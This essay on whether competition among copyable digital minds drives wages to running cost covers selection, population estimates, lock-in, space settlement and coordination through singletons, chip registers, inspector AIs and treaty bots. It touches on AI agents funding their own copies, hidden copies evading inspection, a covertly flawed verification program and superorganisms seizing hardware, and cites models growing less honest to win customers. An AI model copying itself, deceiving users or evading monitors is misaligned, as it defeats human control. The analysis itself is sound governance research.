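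Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Its customers therefore paid about four times what the products cost to make, and the running cost of today's AI includes that markup. Competition could reduce the markup because the supply of chips, unlike that of sunlight, can grow. Amazon already designs its own chips and plans one for late 2027 with ten times the computing power of its current model. Nvidia's profits are good evidence about a shortage that lasts a few years, but weak evidence about who would gain once land or energy became the limit.

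AI systems receive no pay. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe AI agents as acting for "principals", the people or firms that deploy them. A copy of Claude gets chip time and electricity for as long as somebody pays for them. Ownership explains this apparent subsistence wage better than competition does. If customers paid twice as much for the same work, Anthropic and its suppliers would share the increase, and the copy would still get only its chip time and electricity.

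### Who decides on copies

Unlike the lawyer in Hanson's example, today's AI models don't decide whether to be copied. A new copy starts when a customer sends a request and the company has a free chip, so a model's willingness to be copied doesn't affect how many copies run. Selection instead favors the models that customers will buy and developers choose to build.

Customer preferences could protect some non-competitive traits and remove others very quickly. Suppose a model writes a short poem after every job. If customers resent paying for the extra tokens, its developer can train the habit out of the next version, without waiting for poem-writing models to fail in the market. If customers love the poems, rival models will soon write them too. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) also expects public taste to matter. If people enjoy dealing with person-like AI, companies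 may give even household devices charming personalities, and if people dislike it, companies may make AI workers bland and mechanical. But customer choice doesn't guarantee good character, since El and Zou's models often became less honest as they learned to win customers over.

There is also little variation for selection to act on. A million copies of Opus 5.5 have the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. Amazon compared Ergo with twelve other models, and the thirteen belong to about ten families. Customers can add some variety by retraining open-weight models on their own data. But few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so most possible designs for a digital mind have never competed.

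Zhang and Zhang model how the number of competitors could shrink further. A better AI model attracts more users, whose feedback gives its developer more data to improve the next one. Old data lose value over time. If developers learn from new data fast enough to outpace this loss, a small lead keeps growing until one firm has the whole market. Otherwise, similar firms can stay roughly level. Each improvement also makes rival models less valuable, so even a leader that stops investing soon falls behind.

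Zhang and Zhang assume that there are only a few developers, and their simulations add no mechanisms to their theory. Their model therefore explains how one firm could take over but does not show that this is happening. For now, Amazon's Ergo is evidence against such a takeover. Amazon had released no major model for a year, and Fried reports that it started building the "production line" behind Ergo only about 11 months before the launch.

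A market with one winner would look quite unlike the Malthusian forecast, with prices above running cost and perhaps almost no variation between copies.

### How many digital minds there could be

Shiller's report for the research group Rethink Priorities estimates how many digital minds could exist by 2050. He counts AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He leaves open whether any of them would be conscious.

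His main method goes through possible uses one at a time, including virtual friends, assistants, employees and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each use he estimates when a workable product will appear, how many customers it could have and how quickly they will adopt it. The totals are:

| Year | Median | Mean | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
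| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The high figures assume that every use reaches the top of its range at once. In the abstract, Shiller gives a more cautious estimate of "hundreds of millions" by 2050, uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

His second method starts from the world's supply of AI chips. If 0.01% of their capacity goes to digital minds, and each mind needs as much computing as a small language model from 2023, there could be 44 million digital minds in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. With faster growth in chips and a share of 0.1%, there could be 284 billion in 2050. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that a mind needs so little computing. If each needed a thousand times as much, there would be a thousandth as many.

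None of these figures is a forecast of a Malthusian population. Shiller concludes that human demand, rather than computing power, will probably limit the population. People want only so many friends, and Shiller guesses that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week. Research and other economic work could grow in a more Malthusian way, because there is no obvious point at which a company has enough of it. But Shiller notes that the systems doing this work may be the least likely to count as minds, since a good research tool may not need a personality or goals of its own.

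Experts take the possibility of conscious software seriously. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. It asked about computer systems capable of subjective experience, a stricter definition than Shiller's. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 73% chance that somebody will create one, and roughly even odds that this will happen before 2050. People who study digital minds may be more likely than other experts to believe in them.

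### What would have to change

Suppose an agent runs on Ergo and clients pay it only for the coding tasks it completes. On Amazon's figures, it needs about $2.16 per success to cover its computing. If the going rate is $3, it makes a profit of about 55 cents per attempt, or $55 a day at 100 attempts. Today that money belongs to whoever deployed the agent. The owner can spend it on more copies, and rivals can do the same with their own profits, until the rate falls towards $2.16. The forecast about wages therefore doesn't require AI systems to own anything.

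The forecast about values, at least in the form that Hanson and Bostrom gave it, requires AI agents to own property, finance their own copies and keep what they earn. An agent without money can't choose between buying music and buying another copy of itself, so that choice can't affect which agents multiply. At present a person or company has to hold the bank account. Promoters describe AI agents that pay for their own computing, but no independent observer has reliably documented one.

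Shiller writes that "no true free agents exist" and expects few, because there is no clear reason to build them and they could be dangerous. He adds that some people might build them anyway, and that without regulation some of the agents might reproduce. His estimates leave out this reproduction, but a few agents could be enough to start it. If a copy of the coding agent needed a starting balance of $550, one agent that kept its $55 a day could pay for a copy in ten days. If every copy did the same and the rate stayed at $3, there would be about a thousand agents after 100 days. Open weights would make this easier, because the agents could run copies of Ergo on rented hardware without access to a developer's servers. They would still need a way to hold money and a hardware owner willing to rent to them.

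## Whether such an equilibrium would be permanent

Suppose AI agents came to own property and pay for copies of themselves, and their wages fell to the cost of running them. That equilibrium could be permanent, or it could end after a century.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

A state is *absorbing* if there is no way out of it, *stable* if it recovers from small disturbances, and *long-lasting* if ways out exist but rarely open. People who call the Malthusian future permanent could mean any of these.

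Malthusian wages are stable. In the valley example, 10,000 minds earn 1 each, which just covers their running cost. If a fire destroys half of them, the wage rises to 1.41 and copying resumes until there are 10,000 again. If somebody makes 2,000 too many, the wage drops to 0.91 and some minds shut down. But an economy that recovers from small disturbances may not recover from a large one. England's population grew back after the Black Death, and the country later escaped Malthusian conditions anyway.

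An equilibrium can last a very long time without being permanent. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000, which is about as long as people have farmed. Its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be only 1 in 22,000. Any constant chance of ending, however low, makes the equilibrium almost certain to end eventually.

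If the chance of exit instead starts at 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total chance over all future time is about 2%. The equilibrium would then probably last forever, even though people could have ended it early on. So anyone who argues that it would be permanent has to show that the chance of exit by every route shrinks toward zero, and fast enough to keep the total small.

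### Why it might last

Assadi describes two ways that competition could fix the future. The first is that technology stops changing. Farming societies displaced foragers, but the industrial revolution transformed them in turn because it changed which practices worked best. Once no such revolutions are left, the same practices could keep working best indefinitely.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot, so a turbulent past doesn't prove that the future will be turbulent. Barnett's argument that productivity growth must eventually almost stop also suggests that history could settle. However, an end to invention would rule out only the way England escaped, and it might be thousands of years away.

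In Assadi's other route, competition changes what minds want. Someone may later gain the power to stop the competition, but they will then choose a future using values that competition has already altered. Suppose selection removes the love of music over 500 years, and a world government then takes control. The government would have the resources to hold concerts but no wish to, so the loss would be permanent even though the equilibrium had ended.

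Selection could also keep the competition going by changing what the minds want. If it fills the population with minds that value having many copies of themselves, a limit on copying would require them to give up what they care about most.

Poverty might also help the equilibrium last. A mind who earns $2 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run can't take an afternoon off for a political meeting without falling behind on her hardware bill. Poor humans have revolted anyway, but a digital mind could be switched off by whoever controls her hardware.

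Bostrom adds that minds may give up their other aims before anybody forces them to. A city of digital minds might tax drudgery and subsidise music. Unless this makes the city more productive, it will fall behind cities without such policies, so selection would act on cities instead of individual minds. If the city's leaders expect richer neighbours to overrun it in fifty years, they may cancel the subsidies today. Changes that would have taken selection a long time could therefore happen almost at once.

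These *anticipatory effects* would make the bleak future arrive sooner, but they might also make it easier to undo. The musicians in that city still love music and have stopped playing only because they are afraid. If the threat disappeared the following year, they would presumably start again. After many generations without music, their descendants might not, because the taste for it can fade.

The remaining argument is that digital storage could preserve an institution's values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI able to do any human job would let people build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A stored mind can explain what the people who wrote a constitution would have thought about a new problem, which the text alone can't do. Copying errors are easy to control. If each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000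 chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. If the institution keeps copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack can destroy them all.

Learning is a harder problem, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn about it, and what it learns may change its values. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. The institution could brief several copies differently and let them compare conclusions. It could also refuse to think about any idea that seemed likely to change its values, though that would end progress in philosophy. The three authors are less sure about preventing drift than about storage, but they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless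 it met aliens.

Their argument assumes an institution with no serious military or economic rivals, and a Malthusian economy has no such institution. The argument therefore applies more to how long a replacement for competition could last than to how long competition itself could last.

Two of their examples directly concern competition. A libertarian group might establish very long-lasting rules against interfering with individual freedom, and if these covered the freedom to copy oneself, the rules would keep Malthusian conditions in place forever. Or independent groups might send colonists in different directions, after which nobody could ever coordinate all of them.

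### Ways out

A new technology would raise wages only until the population caught up with it. To end the equilibrium, the technology would have to change who can make copies or who holds power.

War has the same limitation, since the survivors would soon replace the dead. A war that killed everyone would end the equilibrium for good, and an essay in Nautilus argues that settling space could make annihilation more likely.

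A war could also end with a winner. Bostrom imagines shifting alliances that each contain both music lovers and drudges. Today's allies can betray each other, but advanced minds might be able to join an alliance permanently by scanning one another and fixing one another's motives. While the outcome was in doubt, the alliances would compete for undecided minds, and some of the music lovers could get good terms. Their partners would be unable to go back on the deal after victory. The winning alliance would have no rivals left, which makes it a kind of singleton. All of this depends on whether minds can verify and fix each other's motives. If they can't, the winners will soon be competing with each other again.

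One competitor might also outgrow the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%. Mergers could produce the same result more peacefully. Competition might also ease before a single power emerges. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research group GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that rivalry between states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

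A power that became dominant could work on staying dominant. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the government had a 95% chance of surviving each step, it would have a 36% chance of surviving twenty steps, which would add up to more than ten million years of rule.

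A self-sustaining singleton would work to preserve itself, but no one works to preserve a Malthusian equilibrium, which persists because no one can stop it. This difference is probably the best reason to doubt that the competition would be permanent. If the chance that such a singleton forms is even 0.1% per century, one will almost certainly form within a million years.

The singleton might also fall apart. Assadi warns that a world government could last a million years, dissolve into competing states, and still have covered only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left. If competition then resumed, the copying of digital minds would resume too. Over a very long time, the world would spend most of its years in whichever condition is harder to leave. For example, if competitive periods last 100,000 years on average and singletons last a million, a singleton would be in charge about 91%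 of the time.

People who live on rent could also end the equilibrium, because they have a surplus. The valley's owner could hold the population at 2,500, which would double wages and halve his rent. He could do this without anyone's agreement, as long as he was able to keep his land. But owners who give up half their rent fall behind owners who reinvest all of it, so after a few centuries most of the land may belong to the owners who reinvested. Many of them would never consider limiting the population, though some might be patient idealists of the kind Christiano described, who have been saving in order to do it. The best chance would come early, while ordinary humans still own a lot.

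Finally, new kinds of mind could upset any settled population. Bostrom notes that even with perfect copying, minds that share modules may combine in ways nobody predicted. He was worried about the safety of pleasant societies, but the same problem would make it hard to keep a society of drudges unchanged.

This makes any particular way of life unlikely to last, but it may not raise wages. If most traders check each other's work, those who skip the checks save money and spread. Cheats then spread by exploiting those who don't check, until the few remaining checkers have the advantage and multiply again. The population could repeat this cycle forever while every trader earned only her running cost.

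### Expansion into space

Space has far more energy and matter than the Earth, so it might seem to offer a lasting escape. The trouble is how fast settlers can reach it. If they spread out in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so

yearly growth of the volume = 3 ÷ years since the expansion began

If a civilization expands through space at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows by 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. Suppose its population grows at a steady 1% a year and matter is spread evenly through space. Resources per mind increase until year 300 and then shrink. By about year 670 they are back to their year-100 level, and by year 2,000 they are about 1/22,000 of that level. If the population doubled every year, it would be growing faster than the volume by the fifth year. Faster ships would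 enlarge the volume but wouldn't change these growth rates.

So expansion into space can't keep wages up for long, but it could change which kinds of minds exist. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what kind of settler would end up at the front of such an expansion. In his model, small ships called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place they haven't reached. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing and that settlers differ in what they want. After long enough, the settlers at the front must be those with the highest average speed anyone can sustain, since all the others have fallen behind.

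These settlers have nothing to spare. Suppose that each colony launches a million seeds and that two of them survive to found new colonies. A colony could instead launch earlier, with fewer resources, and accept that only slightly more than one will survive on average. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Other colonies could then launch earlier still, until an average of exactly one seed from each colony survives. At that point settlers use all their surplus to expand faster, much as Malthusian workers use theirs to produce more workers.

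Selection at the front would also favour very tough seed ships. If one seed in a trillion survives the dust and cosmic rays on a journey, doubling its protection could raise the odds to one in a million, and doubling it again to one in a thousand. Hanson found that a thousand of the toughest seeds would then yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

Most settled space, however, would be far behind the front. When the front is 1,000 light years out, the outermost ten light years contain only 3% of the volume. Hanson reasoned that if settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they will hurry after the front instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation. He compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

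The regions behind the first wave probably would not stay under this pressure, because speed wins territory only where some is still unclaimed. Hanson acknowledged that he had not modelled changes in the stragglers' preferences, property rights among colonies, or slower waves of settlers with other aims who could live on what the first wave left. A second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover half as much volume.

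In the settled regions, selection would depend mainly on whether neighbours can take each other's stars. If they can, selection continues but favours strength rather than speed. Otherwise, each region can live as it likes. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who could remain foragers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at about 80%. Even without that advantage, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. But even in an isolated region, wages would still fall to the cost of running a mind if the minds there copied themselves freely.

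Hanson's result also requires many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his settlers travel in short hops, whereas long-range settlement might take only a few generations. Suppose one type of settler leaves 1% more descendants per generation than another. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of ten light years takes 10,000 generations, over which the first type grows relative to the second by a factor of about 10^43. With hops of 10,000 light years, the crossing takes ten generations and the relative gain is about 10%.

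Very long hops may be feasible. MacAskill reports that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If one launch settled nearly everything, the outcome would depend mostly on who launched and how selection had already shaped them at home, and hardly at all on selection along the way. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

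If people at home changed their minds after the launch, it would be too late to stop most of the settlers. A message to a colony 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and the colony can ignore it. If stars are also easy to defend, MacAskill expects that their first owners could keep them indefinitely, whether they got them in a race or at an auction.

### What would be hardest to undo

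A short period of competition could therefore have permanent effects. Finnveden and his co-authors call a feature of the future *locked in* once the range of likely outcomes has become much narrower, even if the feature itself keeps changing. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can influence how values, institutions and the distribution of power become locked in, and Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, says this could happen in the coming century. MacAskill roughly guesses that about a third of our uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, measured as variance, will disappear this century.

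Some of his mechanisms could preserve whatever competition had produced. He expects minds to be able to edit their own preferences and make some impossible to change, as a political extremist might do to prove his loyalty. A digital worker might make her devotion to work unshakeable to impress a lender. She and her copies would keep that devotion after the lender was gone and nobody needed the work. Designers could also give each new generation of minds the preferences that were profitable at the time.

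Some of the damage would be easier to repair than the rest, depending on what was lost. Low wages would be the easiest to reverse. A ruler who banned further copying in the valley and shared the rent among its 10,000 minds would immediately double their incomes without shutting anybody down. But if the ban lapsed, the population would double every year and soon undo the improvement, and this cycle could repeat many times.

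Lost values would be harder to restore, because somebody with resources would have to want more minds that held them. One surviving music lover, or one stored scan of her, would be enough to start from, since she could become eight billion after 33 doublings. Humans living on rent might want more music lovers, and an archive might have instructions to revive old minds when it became safe.

Competition might bring some values back without help. If it produced human values, as Millidge argued, loyalty and a sense of fairness could evolve again wherever they gave a competitive advantage. A taste that uses resources without giving any such advantage wouldn't return this way, so the return of art would depend on the archive.

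The loss of consciousness would be the hardest to reverse. People who had lost their love of music could still read about it and wonder what they were missing. Minds with no experiences wouldn't suffer from the lack of them, and their customers wouldn't notice, so nobody in that economy would have a complaint to act on. Competition wouldn't restore consciousness either, if it had disappeared because it used more resources than it brought in.

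Researchers who wanted to restore consciousness would need to know which processes are conscious, but they would have no conscious mind left to study. Stored brain scans would help only if running a scan produces experience, and according to integrated information theory, running one on an ordinary computer would not. Keeping some humans alive might be the most reliable protection. An AI that felt nothing could still follow an instruction to keep them alive and well, but somebody would have to give it that instruction, and enough power to carry it out, while there were still people who cared about preserving consciousness.

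## Whether coordination could prevent or end it

Malthusian competition among digital minds could last forever, even if nobody defends it, if the people who dislike it never act together. Bostrom argued in 2004 that they would have to act through a singleton, because any smaller power that protected leisure or consciousness would be outcompeted by rivals that didn't.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

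Bostrom wanted to protect minds that are conscious and still do some things for their own sake. A society could protect them by preventing their competitors from coming into existence, or by changing the rules so that these minds prosper anyway.

Bostrom rejects a ban on unwanted types of mind as the main strategy. Some people alive today would gladly outsource their thinking or give up leisure if it let them make more copies of themselves, and a few of them would be enough to start the process. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Others could appear as minds learn and modify themselves, and preventing that might require a society that forbids experimentation. He would keep only narrow bans, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

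Bostrom seems right about banning kinds of people. But a law could leave the workaholics alone and limit how many copies anyone may make. A workaholic limited to ten copies, like everybody else, doesn't threaten anyone. Such a law changes which minds multiply without deciding which minds may exist, so it belongs to his other approach.

His own example of changing the rules is to tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds. Outsourcing would continue where it was most valuable, so the tax would cost the economy less than a ban. Suppose outsourcers and conscious minds start with equal wealth, which grows by 10% a year for outsourcers and 9% for conscious minds. If the government takes 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the conscious minds, both groups' wealth grows by 9.5% and their shares stay equal.

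The subsidy office would need to know which minds are conscious, and no test can currently settle that. If it paid any mind that passed a test, developers could build cheaper, unconscious minds that pass, and the subsidy would help them spread. The office could instead pay minds that keep the whole structure of a scanned brain. That would protect consciousness according to some theories, but not according to integrated information theory. Subsidising leisure is easier, since an inspector can at least check that a mind isn't working.

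Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on private spending to protect minds that have other interests. Powerful competitors might rob those minds, or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Values might drift. And the protection is a public good, which people are tempted to let others pay for. Suppose a million people would each pay $1,000 to make sure that music lovers survive, and a fund could do it for $100 million. They would all gain if each gave $100. But one person's $100 buys only a millionth of the protection, which is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she and everyone else keep their money.

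Finally, a region can't do this alone. If the tax and subsidy hold its growth to 9.5% a year and an equally rich neighbour full of outsourcers grows by 10%, the region will have 39% of their combined wealth after one century and 9% after five centuries. With digital minds, the gap could widen much faster. Shulman notes that standard economic models suggest an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If the neighbour doubles every four weeks and the region every five, the neighbour will be six times as large after one year and 37 times as large after two.

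If a region limits copying and a neighbour outgrows it, the consequences depend on what the neighbour can do with its size. If the region makes the chips they both need, it can refuse to sell them to anyone who allows unlimited copying. If its territory is easy to defend, it can stay small and safe, though Bostrom would still regret the resources that went to others. His conclusion that control requires a singleton is also less demanding than it sounds, because he counts a stable alliance, or even a moral code that enforces itself, as a singleton. Almost any worldwide agreement that lasted would therefore qualify.

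### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future.

A world government could forbid practices that help win wars or markets but that hardly anyone wants. It might grow out of existing bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries get civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it finds building weapons. At present such bodies generally can't use force. A world government could also come from conquest, for example if one nuclear power learned to block everyone else's missiles, or from something nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought about Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

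*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that, according to several prominent theories of international relations, humanity will probably end up under a world system of governance if it avoids extinction. In the paper, this term means global institutions and norms that can settle disputes, a weaker condition than Assadi's. A system that kept the peace between states might never regulate the copying of digital minds within them.

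Assadi borrows an example of coordination without a government from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got the good spots in turn. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. States have coordinated in a similar way to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a secret copy of a digital lawyer would be harder to detect than a rival in a fisher's spot, because it takes up no visible space.

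Agreements also work only among parties who would all prefer the agreed outcome. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith separates races that every participant dislikes from conflicts with "locusts", who want growth and consumption for their own sake. Two states in an arms race would both rather spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to sign an agreement that a locust, who likes the race, does not. Similarly, lineages that copy themselves only to keep up with rivals would welcome a limit on copying, but a lineage that wants as many copies as possible would not. Selection could favour the second kind, so an agreement that was possible early on might become impossible later.

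If defence is much easier than attack, groups do not need agreements with their neighbours. Groups that were patient enough could compete hard at first, then turn to what they value once they were safe. A protected group would still need a rule about copying within its borders, but it could enforce that rule by itself.

### A lower bound on the probability

If competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that they are all absent:

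P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is their product, 0.21. Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't argue for particular numbers. To bring the bound down to 1%, someone would have to give each condition about a 78% chance of holding even if the ones before it had failed.

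The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might collapse, arrive too late, or do nothing about competition. Someone who is sure that the world will unite within a million years should still use a high first number if selection could transform everyone's values within a thousand. On the other hand, Assadi sets aside futures in which humanity goes extinct or AI seizes power first. If those have a 10% chance, 0.21 becomes about 0.19.

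The weakest premise is that competition must win if all three conditions are absent. Technology might keep changing too fast for any way of life to take over, or rare kinds of mind might have an advantage, as rare plankton do. Competition might also happen to produce a world that people would have chosen, which by definition would not be an evolutionary future. If competition had only an even chance of producing an unchosen future when all three conditions are absent, the bound would drop to 0.105. If there were also a 10% chance of an evolutionary future when at least one condition holds, the overall probability would be 0.105 + 0.1 × 0.79, or about 0.18.

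None of these figures is the probability of a Malthusian equilibrium or of a bad future. Assadi defines an evolutionary future by how it comes about, and leaves open whether it is good. A world with few minds and high wages would be an evolutionary future if rivalry forced everyone to spend most of their income on weapons that nobody wanted. A world government that held the total view of population ethics might choose a Malthusian future, permitting unlimited copying to create as many worthwhile lives as possible.

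### Controlling the hardware

Governments that agreed to limit copying would then have to enforce the limit. If 100 million suitable machines were idle, a single mind whose copies doubled in number every week could fill them in 27 weeks. After that, the population could grow only as fast as factories built more machines.

It makes more sense to monitor machines than minds, because a stored mind is a file that anyone can hide on a disk, while a running mind needs a processor and electricity. Hanson warned in 1994 that people might copy themselves covertly even under a world government, perhaps using cryptography. Encryption can hide what a computer is doing, but the computer still draws power. Hanson's tiny emulation would use 16 watts, so a thousand hidden minds of that kind would use 16 kilowatts, which a single factory could easily conceal. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, the output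 of about sixteen large nuclear reactors. Inspectors might miss a small group but would probably notice a population large enough to affect wages, at least until hardware became much more efficient.

Slowing the supply of machines also makes inspection easier. If hidden copies double every week, inspectors have to find and shut down more than half of them each week to stop their numbers growing. If a shortage of machines slows the doubling to once a year, finding 1.4% a week is enough. A handful of companies make today's most advanced chips, so a register could start at their factories.

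Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Wages are one reason, but an owner could also imprison or torture a mind unnoticed by outsiders, and a thief who copied a skilled mind could take much of a country's wealth. Copying would also break other institutions. A single mind that doubled every week could outvote an electorate of 100 million after 27 weeks, and a government that guaranteed everyone an income would soon go bankrupt.

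Limiting copying doesn't automatically help the minds. Suppose the government in the valley issues 2,500 permits, each allowing one mind to run. The wage is then 2 and the running cost is 1. If minds have to rent their permits from the government, they will bid the rent up to 1 and be left with nothing, as before. A tax of 1 per mind would have the same effect. The minds keep the extra 1 only if they own their permits or the government gives the money back to them. The permits would also have to limit how much computation each mind uses, or employers could get around them by speeding minds up, as they could with a minimum wage.

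### Inspectors, deposits and treaty bots

Inspecting every computer would expose a lot of private information. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. If its source code were public, anyone could check what it was built to do, but they would also need to check that the inspector on the machine was running that code.

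States might accept inspectors and still expect each other to cheat. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for environmental treaties, in which each country deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if it breaks the rules. The deposit deters cheating if

deposit × chance of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a country could gain $50 billion by cheating and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit it would forfeit if caught has to be more than $100 billion to deter it. A deposit might deter a small breach of a copying limit. It would not stop a country that expected secret copying to make it stronger than all the others combined, because that country could take its deposit back.

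The next step would be a *treaty bot*, a machine that rivals build together to enforce their agreement, so that neither has to trust the other to keep it. But one side could hide a flaw in it. Assadi gives an example from the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent to experts but do something malicious. That year, the task was to write software that checks whether an object is a nuclear warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

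Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the treaty bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. This fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough bot, and they think many treaties would need one at least as capable as a human. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve the problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is sceptical, since an AI built like today's neural networks might understand its own code little better than we understand our brains.

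Even a perfect treaty bot, an AI built to enforce an agreement, could enforce only what the parties had already agreed to. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will help much more with enforcement than with bargaining. Stronger enforcement could also help harmful groups. For example, companies might use it to hold a cartel together, and the cartel could then block laws meant to restrain it.

### When copies act as one

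Copies of a single mind might find coordination much easier. Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Some people already have attitudes suited to such self-sacrifice. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

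These groups would be very productive. Suppose an emulation spends sixteen hours a day asleep or resting and works the other eight at 60% of her best. A group could save her at her best moment, run a copy for one short task, then delete the copy and start again from the same saved state. This would yield five times as much work from the same hardware. Most people would refuse to live like this, so Shulman expected superorganisms to outbid them for computers.

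Superorganisms could help with coordination. A superorganism that wanted to keep its wages up could limit its own copying without any law, because no member would secretly defect. A government could staff its police with copies of one carefully tested mind and replace them before their values had time to drift. Rival superorganisms could also set up joint inspection teams with copies from each side. A team could go anywhere and raise the alarm if it found a violation, though somebody would still have to act on it. Its messages would be short and public, and its members would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so neither side would learn the other's secrets.

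These groups could be dangerous to everyone else. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy with a first strike but will lose 90% of its own population when the enemy retaliates. A superorganism might see even that loss as a temporary shortage of members. If it captured enough hardware and doubled every week, it would be back to full strength in less than a month. Threats of punishment would not deter members who don't mind deletion, and a group spread over many countries could survive a crackdown in any one of them.

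Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain and have greater drawbacks than Shulman assumed. Unity seems to get harder as groups grow, since a single brain is more closely united than a family or a species, and a firm more than a nation. A group that keeps restarting one mind also loses what its copies learn in different jobs. There may be no way to merge a copy who has become a good engineer with one who has become a good nurse, and a single mind that is fairly good at both would be worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the same benefits, since an emulation can agree before she is copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay.

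That is a strong objection to the idea that one superorganism would run the whole economy. It matters less for police and inspectors, who apply the same rules everywhere and don't need to invent much. But current AI gives no reason to assume that copies will be loyal to each other. When researchers gave four copies of one language model a shared battery, the copies almost never gave each other power.

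### Acting early or late

Before copying becomes cheap, humans have the power and the spare wealth to limit it, since they own nearly everything, control the governments, and can regulate the few factories that make advanced chips. Their motive is weaker, because the harm is uncertain and far away and the first copies are very profitable. Lawyers and accountants whose fees were falling would have the most urgent reason to object, but they might demand rules that protect human jobs and do nothing for the digital minds.

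Once the population is growing fast, fewer people can stop the problem, even though more can see it. Any country that restricts copying risks falling behind within months, and the new minds may already have votes. Still, many of these minds would resemble the people they came from and would earn more than their running costs, so they would have good reason to want a limit and some money to spend on getting one. Shulman thinks emulations would probably try to create a singleton if they could, partly to escape Malthusian competition. He worries that competition might change their values before they succeeded, so he suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully.

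At the equilibrium, the workers have no surplus to spend on changing it, and they may no longer want to. The owners of the land or hardware hold the surplus, but they have the least reason to give it up and would have to agree among themselves. Bargaining may also be harder for minds close to losing their hardware than for prosperous people, who gain less by fighting for more.

A late limit on numbers would also be harder to impose. The government could hold the valley's population at 2,500 from the start just by refusing permission to create more minds. Once the population had reached 10,000, it would have to shut down three of every four minds or wait for them to leave. It could share out the rent instead, but it would still have to stop new copying.

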